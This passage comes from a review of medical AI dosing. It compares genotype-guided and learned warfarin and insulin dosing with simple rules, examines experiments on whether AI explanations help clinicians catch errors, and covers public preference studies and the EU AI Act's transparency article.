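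Before the trial began, the team had planned to compare these groups and had expected a difference, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The formula used three genetic variants and treated patients without them as having normal sensitivity to warfarin. Other CYP2C9 variants that also lower the dose a patient needs are more common in people of African ancestry. A formula that ignores them would give some Black patients too much warfarin, and Black patients in the genotype group did have more INRs above the range.

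An accurate test can still make dosing worse if the formula adjusts for the result using data from a different population. The same could happen with a learned policy that uses region or ethnicity as an input.

The control groups may explain only part of the disagreement between the trials. Without its Black patients, COAG found a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 7.0 in EU-PACT. Based on the two confidence intervals, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The trials also differed in other ways. For example, genotype results came too late for the first dose in 55% of the COAG patients who should have had them.

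*Pharmacogenetics-Based versus Conventional Dosing of Warfarin* (2015) pools nine trials and finds that genotype-guided dosing raised TTR by 5.6 points compared with fixed starting doses (interval 0.4 to 10.9), and by 3.0 points compared with starting doses that varied between patients (−5.3 to 11.2). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the two effects could easily be the same. The case for giving the control group the same clinical information therefore rests more on the logic of the comparison than on these numbers.

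A trial in India shows how much a weak control group can inflate a result. *Pharmacogenomics-guided cardiovascular therapy in low- and middle-income countries* (2026) reports that median TTR over three months was 42.9% with genotype-guided dosing and 8.8% with standard care. The review calls this about a fivefold advantage. But 8.8% is about eight days in range out of 90, and even the genotype group spent less time in range than EU-PACT patients given standard starting doses. A printed dosing table might have produced much of the same improvement.

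### What genes add to a patient's response

Once doctors have seen how a patient responds to warfarin, the patient's genes should matter less in choosing the dose, as was the case in the Iowa simulator. An Italian trial, *A Randomized Trial of Pharmacogenetic Warfarin Dosing in Naïve Patients*, compared dosing by genotype with dosing by a chart that predicts the maintenance dose from the drug's early effect on the patient. Time in therapeutic range (TTR) was 52% with genotype and 53% with the chart.

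Data from a later trial, GIFT, support the same conclusion. Al-Hammadi, Stephenson and colleagues used data from 1,471 of its patients to build formulas for adjusting the dose between days 6 and 21 of treatment. Without genetic data, the formula explained 74.0% of the variation in the dose patients turned out to need, with an average error of 0.63 mg a day. Adding genetic data raised the share to 77.4% and cut the error to 0.62 mg a day. The strongest predictors were the most recent doses and the current INR, which any clinic already has.

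Unlike the threshold rule, these formulas use the last dose to estimate how sensitive a patient is to the drug. They are ordinary regressions whose terms anyone can read, so a clinic could use this part of a patient's history without a neural network.

GIFT is the best evidence that using genetic information to set doses can still help. *Effect of genotype guided warfarin dosing on clinical events* (2017) studied patients who took warfarin around the time of a hip or knee replacement. Both groups had doses based on clinical factors, so the difference between them comes from the added genetic information.

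| Event | With genotype | Without genotype | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bleeding | 2 | 8 | 0.24 (0.05 to 1.15) |
| INR of 4 or more | 56 | 77 | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.99) |
| Clot in a vein | 33 | 38 | 0.85 (0.54 to 1.34) |

There were no deaths, and the combined risk of these events was lower with genotype-guided dosing. But about two-thirds of the difference came from high INRs, which are a warning sign but often cause no harm. COAG found no such benefit, with 100 patients reaching an INR of 4 with genotype-guided dosing and 92 without it.

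The difference in major bleeding looks more impressive, but better dosing probably doesn't explain most of it, at least in COAG. That trial had 4 cases with genotype-guided dosing and 10 without, bringing the totals for the two trials to 6 and 18. If genotyping had prevented bleeding by preventing overdoses, the extra patients who bled in COAG's control group should have had high INRs. Only one of the ten had an INR above 3 at the time, although one other had no recorded INR.

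### Insulin: learned systems against doctors

Learned dosing systems have been used for more patients taking insulin than patients taking warfarin. Doctors adjust insulin according to blood glucose, which they can measure many times a day, so a trial can show an effect within a week.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and the other learns which doses to give by testing them on those predictions. The researchers also trained the system to imitate doctors, to keep its doses within a safe range.

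The team first compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past cases, using doses from a panel of experts as the correct answers. The system's doses were off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years of experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors. Because this kind of test counts any departure from the experts' dose as an error, it can show that a system agrees with the experts but not that it is better than they are.

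Wang and colleagues then used the system to treat 16 patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and people in hospital for badly controlled diabetes would probably have improved under any competent doctor.

In a later trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either an AI system or senior endocrinologists. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the doctors, according to a 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The team had set a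 non-inferiority margin of 6 points, so the AI was non-inferior to the doctors, but the trial didn't show that it was better.

Doctors also reviewed the AI's doses every day, according to Consultant360. The trial therefore tested an AI under supervision, which may partly explain its safety record.

Senior endocrinologists are a much more demanding comparator than the usual care in many warfarin trials. Matching them would be valuable on a ward that has none. But such a ward could also use a written rule, for example one that adds two units to the evening dose whenever the morning glucose has been high for three days. This trial does not show whether such a rule would have done as well.

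Other insulin trials also lack a comparison with a simple dosing rule. An AI system for type 1 diabetes kept patients' glucose in range 50.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% when physicians adjusted the doses, according to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*. A Beijing trial of mealtime insulin, *A randomized clinical trial for meal bolus decision*, also used physicians as the comparator. University of Virginia researchers tested an algorithm that changes the dose weekly, using two weeks of glucose sensor readings. HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the algorithm increased time in range, but people in the control group adjusted their own doses.

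*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* found the largest improvement. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% in the control group. However, the device changes much more than the dosing policy. Automated systems can adjust insulin every few minutes, according to a doctor quoted by ADA Meeting News, and a very simple rule might also do well if a pump could apply it that often.

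No randomised trial comparing a learned insulin system with a written rule that staff applied consistently seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Learned warfarin policies outside the laboratory

No trial seems to have randomly assigned patients to a warfarin policy learned by reinforcement learning. The withdrawn University of Louisville trial would have been the first. But experts would have chosen the doses for its control group, so even if the learned policy had clearly done better, the trial would not have shown whether a short rule could also outperform the experts.

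The Louisville team planned for 80 patients in each group because they expected the share of INRs in range to rise by 20%. A trial against a good rule would have to detect a much smaller effect. The comparison of centres in RE-LY suggested an advantage of only about two points of TTR, even for a centre that changed much of its dosing. If TTR varied between patients as much as it did in the trial by Nieuwlaat and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would require about 2,100 patients in each group. Fewer would be needed if each patient tried both methods, as in the Danish trial.

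Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-WAR*, tested learned warfarin-dosing software in a non-randomised study of 400 patients at two hospitals in Changsha, China. The software is built around a neural network that uses earlier doses and INRs, and genotype if available. Half the patients used the software and half had usual care. Among 118 patients from each group, matched on age, illnesses and other recorded facts, median TTR was 81.3% with the software and 48.7% with usual care.

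That difference is very large, but the patients chose their own group. Those willing to learn new software may also have been more careful about taking their tablets, and matching on recorded facts can't correct for this. Besides suggesting doses, the software reminded patients to have their tests, alerted doctors when a test was due and let patients and doctors communicate. Patients in the other group chose their own hospital and doctor.

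The matched groups had almost the same number of INR tests (1,210 and 1,223), so more testing doesn't explain the result. But the reminders may have led patients to have tests at more useful times, and seeing the same team throughout may have helped. The adverse event figures are less reliable, because the paper reports rates of 9.6% and 19.7%, but its 18 and 37 events would be 15% and 31% of 118 patients.

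A fairer test would give every patient the same software, reminders and doctors, and randomise whether the suggested dose came from the network or a threshold rule. The rule is six lines of code, so adding it to the software would take almost no work.

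## Experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Trials of dosing software compare whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of explanations on clinicians. Other researchers have tested this effect by giving clinicians AI advice with and without an explanation. The results depend partly on which outcomes the researchers measured.

### How researchers measure explainability

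| Measure | How to get it | Result for the three-row warfarin table |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Count the rows, leaves or inputs | Three rows, one input |
| Fidelity | Count how often the explanation and the model agree | 100% if the table sets the dose, lower if the network does |
| Predictability | Ask people what the model will recommend | Near 100% for anyone who can read a table |
| Rating | Ask people how clear they find it | Probably high |
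| Appropriate reliance | Count how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice | Unknown without an experiment |

A small model can still be a bad one. The three-row table has half as many rows as the RE-LY threshold rule, but it raises the dose by 60% for some patients who are already in range.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still be useless. The forged network left the dose unchanged at 62% of visits, so the explanation "it never changes the dose" would be correct at 62% of visits. Average fidelity can also hide errors about rare patients. Fewer than about one virtual patient in 20 was highly sensitive to warfarin, so an explanation could be wrong about all of them and still match the network for 95% of patients.

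Asking people to predict a model's output is a better test of whether they understand the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Hatherley and colleagues, cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people make these predictions. But a nurse could correctly predict that the three-row table will raise the dose at an INR of 2.2 without noticing that the patient doesn't need a higher dose.

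Appropriate reliance comes closest to what matters for patients, as long as researchers report both how often clinicians follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If 80% of the advice is right, their accuracy gains 4 points from the right advice and loses 1 from the wrong advice. It rises by 3 points overall, though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If only half of the advice is right, their accuracy does not change.

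This measure also counts all mistakes equally, so accepting an unnecessary 10% increase counts as much as accepting a higher dose at an INR of 6. It also depends on knowing which dose was right, and researchers often rely on a panel of experts, who may be wrong.

### Ten practitioners rate a treatment rule

*Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) relied on ratings. Its algorithm used data on 1,056 people from a randomised trial to learn when to give HIV patients zidovudine and zalcitabine rather than zidovudine alone. The resulting policy gives both drugs to any patient who fits at least one of five "if" clauses. Each clause sets a range for age, weight, two blood cell counts and a general health score, and two of the clauses add conditions about drug use or haemophilia.

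The team emailed four questions to seven doctors, two pharmacists and a radiology specialist in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Three questions asked them to rate the new policy, a linear scoring formula and a decision tree from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"). The fourth asked whether they would consider using recommendations in the new format. Nine of the ten rated the new policy above the neutral score of 5, and nine said they would consider using its recommendations. Ratings for the three formats were similar, with a slight preference for the decision tree.

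Nine positive answers from ten people are compatible with a true rate of about 55% to nearly 100%. The email may also have influenced the answers, because it introduced the policy as the team's work and pointed out that the other two formats lacked theoretical guarantees of accuracy.

A bigger limitation is that the practitioners didn't have to use the policy or look for mistakes in it. For example, a 30-year-old man who weighs 70 kg, has the top health score and has a CD8 count of 800 gets both drugs if his CD4 count (a measure of immune strength) is 400, only one if it is 420, and both again if it is 460. There is no obvious medical reason for this. The algorithm draws each range around patients in its data, which can leave gaps between the ranges. A monotone policy, like those Garcia and colleagues studied, couldn't switch back and forth this way. The practitioners could have found the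 gap by reading the policy, but a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't show whether they did.

How compact a policy is also depends on its format. This one fits on a third of a page as a list, but Tschernutter and colleagues calculate that a decision tree might need 120 levels to represent a policy of this size.

### Dosing advice in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured doctors' dosing decisions rather than their opinions. They used the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each of 86 intensive care doctors chose both doses for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the patient, they had no help or saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a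 simple explanation of which inputs had mattered most.

The table shows how far their doses were, on average, from those that doctors chose without help.

| Help | Fluid (ml an hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the doses significantly, and adding an explanation had no further effect. The effect of seeing other doctors' doses wasn't statistically significant. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would have helped them.

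The doctors may not have spent long on the explanations. They took 83 seconds per patient with an explanation and 79 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several commented that the inputs listed as important didn't seem physiologically plausible. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating for the explanations' usefulness was 2.2 among trainees and 2.0 among senior doctors.

Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a valid test of explanations. This weakens the evidence from surveys like the one on HIV drugs. However, a doctor might find an explanation useful because it persuaded her to reject the advice, and measuring how closely she followed the advice would miss that.

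AI dose recommendations can also influence doctors who have already examined the patient and chosen a dose. In a simulation with mannequins, described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation.

### What clinicians do with a recommendation

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied how clinicians reach these decisions by asking 24 of them to think aloud. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and chose four past patients for whom its advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. Participants had no AI advice for the first patient and only a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to the recommendation. For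 the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had used each.

The clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, with or without a chart, and 33% of the time when they didn't see its advice. There were 24 decisions at each stage, so the difference is about two decisions.

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw the recommendation alone (interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (0.51 to 1.66). But their ratings of confidence in the treatment they had chosen didn't differ significantly between displays. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain some of the increase in ratings.

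Half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the AI's advice and rejected others, for example accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or the treatment but not the dose. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation, and a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss it. Of the other clinicians, seven ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. Warfarin advice would also be open to negotiation, since a clinician who doubts a 20% increase can give 10%.

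The chart of measurements also explained only part of each recommendation. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one treatment for each group. The chart showed why a patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should get the treatment. One clinician couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the advice.

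Clinicians often found reasons to doubt a recommendation without any chart, in effect by checking it against a short rule they already knew. Eight expected the AI to follow the usual guideline, which is to give fluids first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Another compared a dose of 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

Eleven clinicians wanted more bedside information, such as how the patient responded to having her legs raised. The equivalent for warfarin would be whether the patient had missed tablets or taken antibiotics. An explanation can show that a policy lacks this information but can't provide it.

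### Whether explanations make doses more accurate

In the experiment closest to warfarin dosing, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 past cases, first alone, then with a neural network's suggested dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). At least a week passed between rounds. Three specialists supplied the reference doses.

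| | Alone | With AI dose | With AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from specialists' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The overall improvement, from 1.14 to 0.89 units, was statistically significant, but neither step alone was. So the explanation may have improved the doses, but this experiment was too small to tell. Clinicians with one to three years of experience benefited most. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the clinicians saw the same cases each time and always had the explanation last. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, although the senior clinicians' doses barely improved.

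It is unclear whether the explanations faithfully reflect the model, because the team added penalties to make them fit medical knowledge after three experts reviewed early versions. This raised the share of the experts' top three factors that appeared among the explanation's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%. For one patient, a cut in insulin had led to higher blood glucose. The original explanation listed this as a reason for a lower dose, and the revised one listed it as a reason for a higher dose.

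The revision makes medical sense, but it changed only the explanation, not the network that chose the dose. If the network really had made that mistake, the new explanation would hide what the original revealed. The experts' scores measure whether an explanation agrees with doctors, not whether it describes the network.

Studies of diagnosis have also found small gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% when a map also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. Only the gain from adding AI advice was statistically significant. In the 13 studies of clinicians' performance reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations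 improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In experiments across many fields, explanations add little on average to the benefit of AI advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

One likely reason is that many explanations contain nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation by how much it could improve a person's decisions, given what she and the AI already know. The paper reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which explanations barely helped people judge the sentiment of texts, and shows that those explanations contained little information that people lacked. Explanations did help in a second experiment, in which people tried to spot deceptive texts.

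By this standard, a warfarin clinician gains nothing from being told that the dose should rise because the INR is 1.7. She would learn more from being told that last week's dose cut hasn't taken full effect, because that might stop her from cutting the dose again.

### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's sudden breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia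 to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

| Model | Accuracy without AI | With AI | With AI and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, and the heatmaps didn't reliably prevent this loss. With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

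This result applies only partly to dosing. A heatmap can highlight an area of the lung, but it can't show that the model is using the patient's age. An explanation of a warfarin dose could list age as the main reason, and a clinician might then object. She can also make a smaller dose change and check the next INR, which gives her another chance to correct a mistake.

A biased dosing policy may not look wrong at any single visit. For example, the genetic formula in the COAG trial probably gave some Black patients too much warfarin because it left out relevant variants. A faithful explanation of such a dose would have been that the patient had none of the three variants tested and so needed a normal dose, and most clinicians would have found that convincing.

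Some explanations increase over-reliance, which means following advice that one should have rejected. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study that included clinical experts, found severe over-reliance on AI advice when the explanation was in fluent text, though text was helpful alongside a visual explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included similar past cases, even though these examples seemed to make the model easier to interpret. The same could happen with the prototype network that Matsson and colleagues used for sepsis, because it uses similar past patients to justify its predictions.

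Explanations can also make people accept more good advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6% with explanations. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

He and colleagues tested the reverse problem, in which the explanation is wrong. In ten cases they shuffled the factors and their effects at random, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. So the benefit depended at least partly on what the explanations contained. However, the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so it is hard to tell how much worse the doses were. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making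 in medicine* also covers ten studies of clinicians' attitudes to AI. In two of them, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should.

### A readable rule against an explained black box

Few experiments compare the two options a warfarin clinic would face, a readable rule or a black box with explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* comes closest. Some clinicians saw a patient's Centor score, which comes from a short rule that adds up points for signs such as fever. Others saw an AI prediction with either figures on the AI's accuracy or an explanation.

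The explained AI led to more accurate judgements. But the clinicians saw only correct AI predictions, so following the AI was always the right choice and the experiment couldn't reveal over-reliance. It therefore provides little evidence about which method would work better in a clinic, where both make mistakes.

The explanations didn't make clinicians confident enough to skip further tests. They recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of patients without strep throat when the AI explained its prediction by listing each factor's contribution, compared with 30% when they had the Centor score. The differences between the AI versions weren't significant.

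*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes a similar comparison without clinicians. The black box had an AUROC of 91.7. An interpretable model, which adds up one curve for each input, scored 90.0, and a predictor built only from explanations of the black box scored 89.5. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its extra accuracy and shows almost as much as the interpretable model would.

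This is a reasonable case for the black box if people can use the explanations as well as a computer can, but the experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect that. The paper also acknowledges that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons. It describes an easy programming mistake that makes explanations predict the opposite of what the black box does. A test of fidelity would reveal this immediately, but a clinician reading a single explanation might not notice it.

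No experiment published by December 2026 seems to have given clinicians a readable dosing rule and a neural network with explanations for the same patients. Such an experiment would need to include wrong recommendations from both, with errors that were equally frequent and equally severe. Otherwise the more accurate method would probably do better regardless of its form.

### Asking for the clinician's own judgement first

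If explanations don't reliably prevent over-reliance, a clinic could instead collect the clinician's and the AI's judgements separately and then combine them, so that the AI can't sway the clinician. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines this method. It was more accurate than showing people explained AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, which covered 1,423 people. Among expert dermatologists, explanations brought no improvement over plain advice, while the separate method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

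Collecting a separate judgement did worse in comparisons where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, because they were right only 51.1% of the time on their own. It is worth doing only if the person knows something useful. Warfarin staff usually know something useful because they can question the patient. A nurse could therefore choose a dose from the threshold rule before seeing the network's recommendation, and refer the patient to a doctor if the two doses differed by more than, say, 10%.

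## What patients, clinicians and regulators ask of medical AI

Even if explanations do little to improve clinicians' decisions, patients may still want them and the law may require them. Researchers have asked members of the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Two British citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who heard expert witnesses and debated for five days before voting on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

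The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. For each use, they voted for one of three systems.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Below human experts | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
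| Random forest | Equal to human experts | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Deep learning | Above human experts | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A full explanation meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end, as they can with the warfarin threshold rule. A partial explanation meant that they knew which facts mattered but not how, which is roughly what a ranking of a network's inputs provides.

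In the two medical cases, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the deep learning system, which was the most accurate but explained nothing. They thought it would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Still, 13 of the 36 jurors in the kidney case thought it at least fairly important for the patient to get an explanation, and at least ten of those 13 voted for deep learning anyway.

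Jurors wanted explanations more in the other two cases, partly to expose bias and partly because a rejected applicant who knows the reason can do better next time. The second argument partly applies to warfarin dosing. A patient who learns that a change of diet has lowered his INR can act on it before his next test, whereas a patient can do little with the reasons for a kidney match. The jurors' votes on the medical cases may therefore not apply to dosing.

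Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may also partly explain the contrast between medical and other uses. Witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, while recruitment staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two cases. The researchers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, without trying to match real systems.

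### A Danish choice experiment

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reached nearly the opposite result with 1,027 Danish adults. Each person made 12 choices, each time picking one of three imaginary hospital AI systems or none. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave to each feature.

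| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance | 6.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
| Severity of the disease | 1.5% |

Explanation counted for about four times as much as performance, but these weights depend on the range of options. Explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all, while performance ranged only from equal to a doctor's to significantly better. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that performed worse than a doctor because they assumed that hospitals wouldn't introduce them. They accept that including such systems would probably have made performance matter more.

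Their detailed results can be compared more closely with the juries' conclusions. Each level of a feature has a score, and a higher score means people were more likely to choose a system with that level.

| Feature | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's: 1.106 | Not as good: −0.270 | None: −0.836 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor's: 0.267 | Somewhat better: 0.052 | Equal: −0.319 |

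If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the total scores of two systems, the standard model for such data is

$$\text{chance of choosing A over B} = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A} + e^{U_B}}$$

Suppose system A performs and explains its decisions as well as a doctor, while system B performs significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanations. Their totals are 0.787 and −0.569, respectively, so an average respondent would choose A about 80% of the time.

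The jurors' choice between the random forest and deep learning was slightly different, because the random forest gave only a partial explanation. The closest Danish equivalent gives A an explanation that is not as good as a doctor's. The totals are then −0.589 and −0.569, so respondents would split almost evenly. In the stroke case, however, 31 jurors chose deep learning and only five chose the random forest. Both systems were at least as accurate as human experts, so the lack of a below-expert option in the Danish study can't explain the whole disagreement.

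The rest of the difference probably comes from what people knew when they chose. Jurors had spent days on the subject and had heard from people whose treatment depended on such decisions. The Danish respondents read a short introduction, which warned that AI can make errors, treat patients unfairly and be difficult to explain. They then saw performance described as "significantly better", without being told how many patients that would help. The juries are better evidence of what people want after careful thought, and the survey is probably closer to what a patient would answer in a waiting room.

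Other surveys show the same disagreement. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology choice survey in which patients gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). Patients who had used AI before cared even more about explainability (29.5%, against 16.0% for accuracy). By contrast, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people set the balance themselves on a sliding scale and favored accuracy.

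### A trade-off that may not exist

On the sliding scale, people could gain accuracy only by giving up explainability. The instructions said that an ideal AI would have both, but that in practice a more accurate one is often harder to explain. The juries' three systems had the same trade-off built in. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no need to trade one quality for the other.

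The juries never considered a system with both a full explanation and accuracy close to the best available. Warfarin dosing may allow such a system. A written algorithm did about as well as a computer program in the trial by Nieuwlaat and colleagues, and the threshold rule performed nearly the same as a neural network in the RE-LY records. On this evidence, a juror who cared only about accuracy would have no strong reason to reject the readable rule.

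Whether patients prefer accuracy or explanation would become relevant to warfarin dosing if a trial found that a network dosed better, and people would need to know how much better. An extra two percentage points of time in range is about seven days a year, and some patients might prefer a rule that their nurse can explain. An increase of 15 points would be harder to turn down. Researchers could offer patients these amounts in a choice experiment, and the results would be more useful to a warfarin clinic than a general preference for accuracy or explanation.

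The strongest Danish preference, for a doctor to be responsible, favours neither method. A doctor can take responsibility for a dose from a table or a network, although she may find the network's dose harder to defend.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often tell researchers that they want explanations. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI. But the survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it, so they had little reason to choose anything else. Physicians may also value explanations more than patients do because they are responsible for the treatment.

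Interviews show that the preference for explanations depends on the task. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) interviewed clinicians about software that reads heart tracings. Most didn't need to know how an algorithm reached its result as long as its accuracy was guaranteed. Some thought their own reading of a tracing was partly instinct. Others pointed out that emergencies leave no time to study an explanation, and one wanted "to know less" because there was already too much to take in. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak.

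The condition about accuracy matters because nobody can guarantee that a dosing policy will be accurate for every patient. Warfarin clinics also have more time than emergency departments to consider an explanation.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with 14 experts in Australian critical care. The experts valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar cases, and only if the explanations were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do. They also wanted the system to be accurate, fit into their work and agree with their own reasoning, although such agreement doesn't make an explanation faithful to how the system works.

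Clinicians ask for the reasons behind a particular result more often than they ask to understand the whole model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviews 16 articles on explainability from the user's point of view. Fourteen stressed explanations produced after the model had run, four discussed the model itself, and three discussed what happened to the data beforehand. This may partly reflect what researchers showed clinicians, since someone who has only seen black-box models accompanied by charts can't easily ask for a readable rule instead.

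*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) reports that perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or an example of what would have changed the advice. One liked that the tree left room for "my own decision making". They also asked for more complex branches, which could make the tree harder to read.

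None of these studies of clinicians set a price on explanations in lost accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the juries.

### European Union: duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets its main requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that recommends drug doses normally needs this assessment.

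Article 13 covers transparency. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for those who deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. For a warfarin policy, the deployer would be the clinic. The developer must also supply instructions that cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the measures used to test it
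- circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create a risk to health
- its performance in particular groups of patients, when appropriate
- details of the input or training data, when appropriate
- information that helps to explain or interpret its output, where applicable

Article 13 of the Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret an AI system's output, but it mentions information for explaining the output only "where applicable". It doesn't ban black boxes or include Rudin's proposed requirement that developers use an interpretable model where one performs as well. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) goes further than this wording by interpreting the Act as requiring any AI in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

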